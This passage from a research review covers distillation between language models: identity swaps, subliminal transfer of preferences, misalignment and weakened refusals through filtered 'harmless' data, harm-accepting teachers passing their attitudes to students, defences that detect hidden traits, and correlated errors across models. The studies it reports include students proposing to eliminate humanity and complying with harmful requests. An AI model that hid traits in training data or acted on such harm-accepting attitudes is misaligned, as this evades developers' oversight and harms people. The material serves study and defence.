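When the prompt called GLM "Claude", all four markers became more common. This brought GLM closer to Sonnet, the real Claude model, on the "with you" opening and "genuinely". But in these scenarios Sonnet almost never wrote "I appreciate" and never used an em dash, so GLM moved away from it on those two. GLM's average distance from Sonnet across the four markers rose from 51 points by default to about 56 when it was called Claude.

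The researchers conclude that GLM has learned a stereotype of how Claude talks. People who write about chatbots tend to quote their most noticeable habits, so a model that learned partly from such writing might overdo them. The study compared GLM only with Sonnet 4.6, so GLM could instead be imitating an older Claude. Four hand-picked markers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they show that GLM associates the name Claude with a way of writing, which the label hypothesis doesn't predict.

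### A Qwen model trained on Claude's answers

A line in the system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but training on Claude's answers does, so it might pass on more of Claude's character. The July fine-tuning experiment included a small test of this on the large Qwen3.5 model that called itself Claude in 40.3% of its answers after the fine-tuning. The researchers asked it 20 questions on sensitive Chinese topics, five times each, and asked its teacher, Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-4o the same questions.

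Qwen kept its own positions after fine-tuning. Every fine-tuned version asserted the Chinese government's line significantly more often than the two teachers, which almost never did. The version trained on Claude's answers called Taiwan an inalienable part of China all five times. Sonnet 4 called Taiwan's status "complex and contested", and GPT-4o gave a similar answer.

*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, by cgorlla, reports the same result with a Chinese teacher and an American student. After DeepSeek V4 Flash trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS on finance tasks, the student still answered political questions like the original model, although the teacher's own answers were very different. This is a company's account of its own product, but it fits the idea that students mostly keep their original boundary on subjects the training data don't cover.

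The Qwen test counts against a strong version of the character hypothesis, in which a student that takes on Claude's identity also takes on every trait it associates with Claude. On that version, the student should have become more candid about Taiwan without training on any political answers, as GLM did when its prompt named it Claude.

This result is weaker evidence against the hypothesis in general. The student claimed to be Claude less than half the time, so it may have answered most of the political questions as Qwen. Qwen models may also be an unusually hard case, since Qwen3 235B gave no uncensored answers even when its system prompt identified it as Claude. Repeating the fine-tuning with GLM, whose political answers do change with its identity, would be a fairer test.

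### Has Claude's text merged into Kimi's persona?

Kimi K3 sometimes claimed to be Claude without prompting, yet its behaviour didn't change when the system prompt gave it that name. The identity-swap researchers suggest that any Claude text in its training merged into its single default persona, so there is no separate Claude persona for the name to trigger. If this third hypothesis is right, K3 might behave like Claude even when it calls itself Kimi.

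The swap test couldn't easily have found a second character in K3. K3 gave deceptive answers 1% of the time both by default and as Claude, so there was almost no room for improvement. The API filter blocked most of the political questions. K3 also adopted Claude's name in only five of ten runs, so the added line may often have had no effect. The remaining evidence is mainly the style markers, which had room to change but hardly did.

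If Claude's text had merged into K3's persona, K3 should resemble Claude in ways that other well-trained assistants don't. K3's honesty doesn't show this, because GPT-5.2 was just as honest in the same scenarios. K3 was statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet on seven of eight personality traits measured by questionnaire, but GLM matched Sonnet almost as well. K3 was also much closer to GPT-5.2 than to Claude on the two markers that most clearly separate them, the "with you" opening and the em dash.

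The best evidence for a merger is informal. The researcher Jan Betley, whom thezvi quotes, asked K3 how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Like Claude, K3 gave a lower probability when the question involved investing in Anthropic. Moonshot has no reason to train its model to favour a competitor, so this bias is stronger evidence than honesty, which any developer might want. But the quoted post includes no figures and no test of whether GLM or Qwen share the bias. K3 could also have picked up a favourable view of Anthropic from the web.

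The merger hypothesis seems plausible for K3 but has had little direct testing. GLM fits a limited form of the character hypothesis. It can adopt a version of Claude's manner, but most of the change in its political answers and its honesty came from cues that didn't require Claude's name. Qwen fits the label hypothesis best, at least on political questions. These results don't show where the models learned about Claude, since a model can learn how a chatbot behaves from articles describing it. Researchers could find out what distillation adds by running the identity swap on the same model before and after training it on Claude's answers.

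Even that experiment would miss behaviour that doesn't depend on a name. In the tests by Berczi and colleagues, every model that shifted far towards harm also adopted the persona's identity, but the researchers had deliberately given those models a persona. Tang and Yen gave their student models no new identity, and the students still took on their teachers' attitude to harming people.

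## Traits passed on through data that do not show them

Tang and Yen used science answers to shift a student model's attitudes to harm. This is an example of subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data whose content is unrelated to the trait. Researchers first demonstrated it with lists of numbers, which are much less likely than science answers to contain hints of the trait that a filter might miss.

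### A preference for owls

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) described the effect, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The researchers told a model in its system prompt that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in a fixed format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt, and asked it in many ways what its favourite animal was.

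According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026), the GPT-4.1 student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite animal. According to *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, a report on the paper by the Spanish news agency EFE, the students' preferences moved towards the teacher's across ten animals and trees.

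The same method passed on misalignment, meaning harmful or hostile conduct across many subjects. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number lists it generated. In a version closer to ordinary distillation, this teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct answers with harmless reasoning. The students still became misaligned, and one proposed eliminating humanity when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Students of well-behaved teachers did not become misaligned.

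The researchers read many examples and asked language models to classify them, but neither method reliably detected the traits in the data. They also found the effect in computer code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) compared three ways of passing misalignment on through harmless data: sampled text, the teacher's probabilities and on-policy distillation. In experiments that varied the teacher and the data separately, the teacher determined the direction of the student's shift and the data determined its size.

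### What a list of numbers can carry

A system prompt about owls slightly changes how often the teacher picks each number. Suppose, with invented figures, that it raises the probability of one number from 1% to 1.1%. Nobody would notice this in a single list, but in 10,000 lists of ten numbers, that number would appear about 1,100 times instead of 1,000, and random variation would typically change the count by only about 30. Training on all the lists can pick up this difference and many others like it.

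A model uses many of the same weights to choose numbers and to answer questions about animals, so training a student to make certain numbers more likely can also make it more likely to answer "owl". The link between those numbers and owls is an accident of how that particular model turned out. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) produced a preference this way without a teacher. They trained models on random numbers and estimated how far each number would push a model towards naming a particular animal, such as the elephant, as its favourite. Then they trained a new copy on the same lists but left selected numbers out of the loss, and its favourite animal changed. The numbers that worked differed between models, even when the models were trained with the same recipe from different random seeds. The paper is a preliminary note, and Long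 and Paulo say they aren't sure why the method works.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a prompt such as "You love cats" had much the same effect on a Qwen and a Gemma model as adding one fixed vector to their internal activations. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. This account also explains why some preferences don't pass on. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs never made the original Qwen model name the animal, and students didn't learn those preferences either.

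A student can also learn a related trait instead of the teacher's own. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's exact preference could therefore miss a shift. Animal preferences can also affect images. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used a student model to interpret the prompts for an image generator, which then drew the student's preferred animal more often. Preferred colours and styles didn't carry over.

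### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues prove that if a student and its teacher start from the same weights, a small step of training the student to imitate the teacher can't move it away from the teacher. The proof for the simplest case, where the loss is squared error, is only a few lines long.

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and suppose the teacher's training moves them by a small amount $\delta$. For an input $x$, let $J$ be the matrix that gives how fast each of the model's outputs changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs on $x$ then change by about $J\delta$. The student, still at $\theta_0$, takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With learning rate $\eta$, its weights move by

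$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\,\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The dot product $\delta\cdot\Delta$ is positive when the student's weights move partly in the teacher's direction and negative when they move against it. Here it equals a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative for any input.

For example, if a teacher with two weights and one output moves by $\delta = (0.3, 0.4)$, and $J = (1, -0.5)$ on a number prompt, the teacher's output changes by $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$. The student then moves by $\Delta = \eta \times (0.1, -0.05)$. Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but $\delta\cdot\Delta$ is still positive, at $0.01\eta$. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small step that reduced some loss, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged.

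Transfer can be zero when the teacher's change doesn't show in its outputs on the chosen inputs. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a one-step case and concludes that highly structured inputs can prevent transfer in this way. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated successful transfer with a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Their student learned to classify digits without training on any images of handwritten digits or on the teacher's scores for the ten digits.

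The theorem covers one small training step, while real distillation takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that a teacher that has moved further gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may then recover a smaller share of the teacher's change. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), a trait passes on over a whole training run only if the accumulated push towards it outweighs all the other movements along the same direction.

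The theorem also concerns a change in weights, but the owl teacher had the same weights as its student and differed only in its prompt. The vector that Blank and colleagues found may connect the two cases, since adding a fixed vector to a model's activations is much like changing its weights slightly.

### How much the training method matters

Researchers have disagreed about when subliminal learning happens. Most experiments trained only the small set of weights that LoRA adds, and some researchers found no transfer when they trained all of a model's weights. One group concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA.

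Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trace much of the disagreement to the amount of data and the learning rate. They trained students on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. A student with all its weights trained named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while one with the smallest possible LoRA adapter did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of student acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect. Larger adapters learned less of the preference from 40 passes over 10,000 lists than from two passes over 25,800.

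Feng and colleagues suggest that learning to love cats is a simple change to the model, so a student that can change only a little, or that has too many examples to memorise, is more likely to learn it as a way to fit all the examples. They also found that ordinary gradient descent passes on the trait if there is enough data, although Blank and colleagues had argued that this requires an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

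A test on one student model is therefore weak evidence about whether a dataset is safe for another. Feng and colleagues recommend asking everyday questions as well as direct ones, because many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and advice.

### Do teacher and student need the same starting model?

Most teacher and student models in disputes over distillation, including Claude and Kimi, don't share a base model. If subliminal learning needs a shared base model, it mainly affects developers who train new versions of a model on its own output, or the many companies that fine-tune the same open model.

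Cloud and colleagues found that numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to a student model built on GPT-4.1 nano, but not to one built on Qwen2.5. Preferences also passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. The *Nature* paper limits its claim to models with "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

Blank and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in June 2026 from more indirect evidence. They checked whether adding a trait's vector to a model helped it predict text from a teacher with that trait, rather than training a student on another model's numbers. The vectors helped most reliably on text from the same model, and adding OLMo's own vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

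*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. The researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained a copy of the original on text the improved model wrote. In one setup the copy reached 59.8% accuracy, 32.5 points above its starting level. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although the same Nemotron model reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

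Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different models. They used small Pythia and OLMo models, which have published versions that differ only in their initial random weights, pretraining text or the order of that text. Students trained on number lists, and the researchers compared each student's probability of naming the teacher's animal with that of matched control students. The table shows how many students exceeded every control and the typical gain among those that did.

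| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
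| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row shows more successes than chance would produce. Between Pythia and OLMo, for instance, 774 students beat every control, while chance would produce more than 229 only 5% of the time. But the gains between different models are small, and the median covers only the successful students. The strongest Pythia results between models often came after such long training that the students got worse at ordinary text.

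These results don't contradict the theorem. It shows that a shared starting point is enough for the first step of distillation to move the student toward the teacher, but it doesn't rule out transfer without one. The starting point is a model's weights when distillation begins. Two models with the same initial random weights no longer share a starting point once they have been trained on different text, so only the two same-model rows meet the theorem's condition.

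The findings can also be reconciled with Cloud's. Cloud and colleagues counted students' answers over a small number of runs, which could easily miss a gain of two points, whereas Tang and colleagues measured probabilities over thousands of runs. Feng and colleagues also report weak transfer between different base models. Most likely, a shared base model makes the effect many times stronger but isn't necessary.

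A crude signal in the numbers may also transfer more easily to other models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that kept only the frequencies of the first numbers in its answers. Pythia students still picked up 40% to 92% of the original preference, but OLMo students picked up only 5% to 36%. Earlier work on larger models had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers between answers removed most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) takes this as a sign that the signal depends on internal structures shared by teacher and student. If so, results from small base models may overstate how much transfers between large assistants.

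On-policy distillation seems to pass traits between different models much more effectively. A preference for bears passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. But the teacher's probabilities can reveal the preference directly, since a teacher that loves bears gives "bear" a higher probability even where the text never mentions one. In one test, Tang and colleagues kept only the teacher's ten or so most likely tokens at each position and removed animal names from the loss. Almost nothing then passed from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million.

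Transfer also depends on which model is the teacher. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. A trait that fails to transfer from one model to another may therefore still transfer in the opposite direction.

Traits may pass between different models more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model that favored, for example, the United Kingdom answered everyday instructions, and filters removed every visible reference to the country. Students built on other models still picked up the preference. Later investigators found that people and language models could often spot subtle traces of it by reading the answers. This kind of transfer may simply be ordinary learning from hints the filters missed.

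### Correct answers that change attitudes to harm

*Imprinting* is the clearest test of whether ordinary distillation data can change the values of a student from another model family. Tang and Yen made two teachers from Qwen3 32B using 22 short scenarios, each ending in a choice between accepting harm to people and avoiding it. They trained one teacher towards accepting harm and the other towards avoiding it.

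ManagerBench tests a model's attitude to harm by having it act for an organisation and choose between achieving a goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original Qwen3 model avoided harm in 50.6% of cases, the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%. Their scores on knowledge and reasoning tests barely differed.

All the teachers, including the original model and a neutral control, then answered 16,364 science and technology questions. The researchers kept only the questions that every teacher had answered correctly at least once, so each student trained on correct answers to the same questions. None of the data contained harmful requests or refusals.

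The students were Qwen2.5 7B, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B and Mistral's Ministral 8B. All three improved on the science questions and moved towards their teacher's attitude to harm. Qwen2.5 students avoided harm 58.7% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31.0% after learning from the harm-accepting one, a gap of 27.7 points. For Granite the gap was 23.5 points. The teachers were 31.4 points apart, so the students inherited most of the difference.

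Granite's result is the stronger evidence of transfer between families, because Alibaba made both Qwen models and may have pretrained them on similar text. The effect also depended on the teacher. When the researchers made a similar pair of teachers from a Mistral model, Ministral showed a smaller gap and Granite almost none. As a side effect, the harm-avoiding students also became more cautious when only property was at stake.

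Tang and Yen also tried on-policy distillation with the same Qwen3 teachers on 6,943 knowledge questions. Students of the harm-accepting teacher again avoided harm less often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher, by 28.4% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5 and by 33.4% to 42.5% for Granite.

### The tokens that carry the difference

If two teachers answer the same physics question correctly, the question determines most of their words. Divergence tokens occur at positions where the teachers would choose different tokens. To find them, Tang and Yen gave both teachers the same text up to each position and compared their most likely next tokens. A token counts if it is the most likely one for the teacher that wrote the answer but not for the other teacher.

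About 2% of positions were divergence tokens. The harm-accepting teacher's divergence tokens included "spread", "how" and "rather", and the other teacher's included "hold" and "outcome". None of these words has an obvious connection to harm. The context matters more than the word, since "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the other teacher's.

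The researchers then trained new students on the same answers but left these positions out of the loss. As a control, they left out the same number of positions at random.

| Student | Gap with all tokens | Gap without random tokens | Gap without divergence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.7 points | 27.1 points | 19.6 points |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 23.5 points | 26.1 points | 9.5 points |

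Leaving out the divergence tokens removed more than half of Granite's gap and over a quarter of Qwen2.5's, and did not significantly reduce accuracy on science questions. In earlier experiments with number lists, leaving them out suppressed most of the transfer. Much of it remained with prose, perhaps because prose also contains smaller differences in probability that never change which token is most likely.

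The method would be hard to use as a safeguard because finding divergence tokens requires a second teacher that differs in the trait, and a developer who buys answers from another company's model has only one teacher.

### Rewriting and later training

Rewriting the teacher's answers is more practical, since any developer can ask another model to paraphrase them. Tang and Yen had each student model do this before training. In every combination of rewriter and student, students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than students of the harm-accepting one. For Granite students, the gap was about 22 points when Qwen2.5 rewrote the answers, 15 when Ministral did, and 7 when Granite did.

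The rewriter can also have a larger effect than the teacher. When Qwen2.5 students learned from the unmodified Qwen3 teacher, their harm avoidance fell by 14.5 points if Ministral rewrote the teacher's answers and rose by 18.6 points if Granite did. This 33-point difference is larger than the gap between students of the two opposed teachers.

Rewriting may have failed to remove the effect because it changed too little. After Qwen2.5 rewrote the answers, 63% to 66% of the words the researchers had picked from divergence positions were still divergence tokens. The signal could also lie partly in meaning, such as which consideration an explanation mentions first. Either would help explain why this effect survives paraphrasing and passes between model families much better than preferences hidden in numbers.

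Tang and Yen next tested whether safety training after distillation could remove the attitude. They tried both supervised fine-tuning on safe answers and preference training on pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The table shows how often the students avoided harm.

| Student | Qwen3 teacher | After distillation | After safe answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
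| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 45.6% | 3.1% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 3.5% | 39.3% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | Original | 44.7% | 7.6% | 72.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 4.1% | 65.5% |

After fine-tuning on safe answers, the students complied with more harmful requests and did worse on science questions. Preference training made every student more careful. It reduced the gap between students of the two teachers from about 17 points to 7 for Granite, but only from about 15 to 13 for Qwen2.5. A developer who saw only the improvement from 31.0% to 39.3% might think the training had fixed the problem, but an identical student with a different teacher scored better than 39.3% before the training.

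### Refusals after hidden transfer

The harm-accepting teacher's students didn't become consistently more willing to comply with harmful requests. On HarmBench, a test made up of such requests, the Qwen2.5 student of the original teacher complied with 21.0% and the student of the harm-accepting teacher with 20.5%. For the Granite students, the rates were 9.0% and 7.0%, respectively.

The original Qwen3 teacher complied with 4.5% of HarmBench requests, the harm-accepting teacher with 5.5% and the harm-avoiding teacher with 5.0%. The students therefore had almost no difference in refusals to inherit, so their results don't show that refusals resist hidden transfer.

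In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) created teachers with weakened refusals by subtracting a vector, at five strengths, from the activations of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They then trained a copy of the original model on each teacher's answers to harmless prompts from a set of 1,000. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model answered unsafely, as judged by GPT-4.1.

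| Strength of the change | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 23 | 12 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 59 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 83 | 41 | 94 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 92 | 60 | 97 | 33 |

The transfer ratio is the student's rise divided by the teacher's. For Qwen2.5 at the greatest strength, this is $(60-6)/(92-4) \approx 0.61$, so harmless answers alone gave the student about three fifths of the teacher's loss of safety. Llama 2 students barely changed until the teacher had lost almost all its refusals, and then took on 25% to 32% of the loss. Stronger safety training in Llama 2 might explain the difference.

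Triggered refusals didn't measurably pass to students through sampled text, but in König and colleagues' study, sampled text was enough to pass on a general weakening of refusals. Such a weakening probably affects the wording of most answers, so the answers may also have contained visible cues, such as fewer warnings. König and colleagues tested only students and teachers with the same base model. They note that they didn't run a control in which they subtracted a random vector. Without one, some of the effect could come from disturbing the teacher in any way.

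### Finding a trait that nobody suspects

Most of these remedies work only if the developer knows what to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose a way to find an unknown trait from changes in the student's weights. They have one teacher produce several datasets on different tasks and fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each. A trait of the teacher should shift every copy's weights in much the same direction, while the useful skills should differ from task to task.

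The method averages the weight changes and then scales down the directions on which the copies disagree. Suppose three copies move by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the direction of a hidden trait, and by 5, 2 and 2 along the direction of a skill. The skill has the larger average, 3 against 1, but dividing each average by the variance across the copies gives about 150 for the trait and 1.5 for the skill, so the trait stands out. The developer can then exaggerate the change in that direction, read what the model writes, and remove the direction if the result looks undesirable.

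In tests on Qwen2.5 7B, the method recovered hidden animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance. It returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, so someone still has to interpret the exaggerated model's behaviour. An attitude to harm might be harder to recognise than a preference for owls, because it shows only when a model faces a choice like those in ManagerBench.

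## Shared teachers and shared mistakes

Tang and Yen's student models picked up a teacher's attitude to harm from science answers that were all correct. A mistake can pass to a student more directly, through answers that contain it. Suppose a teacher model's answers often wrongly name paracetamol, rather than ibuprofen, as the common painkiller that can cause stomach bleeding, and two companies train chatbots on those answers. If both chatbots repeat the mistake, a user who checks one against the other may take their agreement as confirmation, although both answers come from the same teacher.

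Two models have correlated errors when they make the same mistakes more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. Researchers have found such errors in models from many companies, but determining how many come from shared teachers is much harder.

### What two models can share

A model's lineage is the set of models it descends from, through its weights or its training data. Two models can be related in several ways, each with a different route by which a mistake can reach both.

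| What the models share | Example | How both get the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student of R1 and Alibaba's own Qwen2.5 32B assistant, which started from the same base model | The base model already makes it, and later training doesn't remove it |
| A teacher | DeepSeek's students of R1, some of which started from Qwen models and others from Llama | The teacher's answers contain it |
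| Web data | Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, which different organisations trained on the Pile, a public text collection | The same pages contain it |
| A grader | Two models that learn by reinforcement learning from the same model's grades | The grader gives the wrong answer a high score |

People wrote most web pages, so models trained on the same web data don't always share a teacher. But if two developers both collected a page that ChatGPT wrote, ChatGPT is an indirect teacher of both their models. A shared grader is the hardest relationship to see from outside, since the student may never train on text the grader wrote.

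Related models usually share more than one possible source of the same mistakes, such as a teacher, starting weights or training data. The Qwen models distilled from R1 have the same teacher, related starting weights and much of the same web data, so we can't tell from their agreement alone which of these caused it. Starting weights may matter more than data for some failures. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that assistants from one pretraining run fail to refuse nearly the same requests, while assistants from separate runs on the same data share fewer of these failures.

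### Measuring shared mistakes

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and both get 80 right. The table compares the results expected from independent errors with invented results for two related models.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Related models |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 70 |
| Only one right | 32 | 20 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7 | 5 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3 | 5 |

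One measure is how often the models choose the same answer when both are wrong. A question with $k$ options has $k-1$ wrong ones, so models that pick among them at random match at a rate of $1/(k-1)$, or about 33% for four options. The related models match in 5 cases out of 10, or 50%, and the excess over 33% is a sign of correlated errors.

This measure ignores how often the models are wrong together, which rose from 4 questions to 10. An error correlation measures that instead. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the shares of questions that each model gets wrong and $w_{12}$ is the share that both get wrong, then

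$$r = \frac{w_{12} - w_1 w_2}{\sqrt{w_1(1-w_1)\,w_2(1-w_2)}} = \frac{0.10 - 0.04}{0.16} \approx 0.38$$

The correlation is zero if the two models' errors are independent and one if they miss exactly the same questions. It doesn't show whether they give the same wrong answers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine the two ideas in a measure called CAPA:

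$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models give the same answer, right or wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. In the example, $c_{\text{obs}} = 0.75$ and $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3 \approx 0.65$, so $\kappa \approx 0.28$. The full version uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that split 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 between the same two options count as similar even though their top answers differ.

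All three measures correct for accuracy in some way, which the response-similarity score from Lee and colleagues does not.

### Hundreds of models compared

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both wrong | Rate for random wrong answers |
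|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random wrong answers would. The random rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options.

Two models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs of similar accuracy, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. The fitted effects of accuracy add up to about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on HELM when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HELM, then, high accuracy in both models predicted shared errors better than having the same developer did.

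The regression had no variable for a shared teacher, so it would treat a Llama model and a Qwen model that both trained on GPT-4's answers as unrelated. Some links between models may also be undisclosed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 97% for two Llama models with a known connection. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between text-unicorn and Palmyra. Either an undisclosed link or an error in the leaderboard's records would explain the 99.87% figure.

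Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The researchers left out pairs from the same developer so that distillation and continued training within a company wouldn't affect the result, but they still compared models from different developers that may both have trained on ChatGPT's answers. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Model-written training data could partly explain this, but so could developers using the same public datasets or hiring raters with similar tastes.

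### Other reasons for agreement

The one-in-three baseline holds only if the wrong options are equally tempting, but people who write tests try to make some wrong answers look right. If one wrong option attracts 80% of all mistakes and the other two attract 10% each, two models that err independently would agree $0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 66\%$ of the time when both are wrong, which is more than the average on HELM. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes this kind of attraction, reporting that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

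Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for wrong options that tempt many models. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers coincide on each question, and counted only agreement above that level. Most pairs still had some, so tempting options don't fully explain the shared mistakes. The adjustment may also remove too much. If nearly every model had learned a mistake from the same teacher, the other 36 would make it too, and the adjustment would attribute it to the question.

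The same study found that models that write alike also tend to make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou measured how alike two models write by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts, since texts with many sequences in common take less space when compressed together. They then removed any similarity that came only from using the same characters equally often. Across ten separate benchmarks, the adjusted agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the model pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139). A shared teacher would produce this pattern, because students copy its phrasing along with its mistakes, but so would shared weights or training on the same web pages.

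A wrong answer key can also make models seem to share a mistake when they all gave the right answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in the MMLU-Pro benchmark, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some of these, all 37 chose the same option, so those answer keys would be the first to check.

One attempt to measure this effect found it small. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates. The models' errors correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those answers changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others, which suggests that much of the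 agreement came from the questions themselves or from knowledge that most models share.

The format of a test also affects the pattern of models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the order of the answer options for 24 models. Beyond differences in skill, the largest pattern in their errors followed the answer letters instead of the questions, mostly because one small Llama model favoured a particular letter. A stricter scoring rule removed this effect, and the small pattern that remained came partly from two pairs of nearly identical models.

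Forecasting tests have a different problem, because every model's error depends on the same outcome. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These figures overstate how much the models share, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without either having made a mistake.

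As models become more accurate, their mistakes could become more alike without any change in lineage, because the questions they still miss may be those with the most tempting wrong answers. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and doubt that difficulty explains the trend they observed. Kim and colleagues point out that their own measure treats all wrong answers alike, although accurate models may prefer those that are nearly right.

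### Isolating the teacher

A simple model shows why these studies can't settle where shared mistakes come from. Let a model's error on a question be $e_i = b + u_i$, where $b$ is a part common to both models and $u_i$ is the model's own part, independent of everything else. The correlation between the two models' errors is then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

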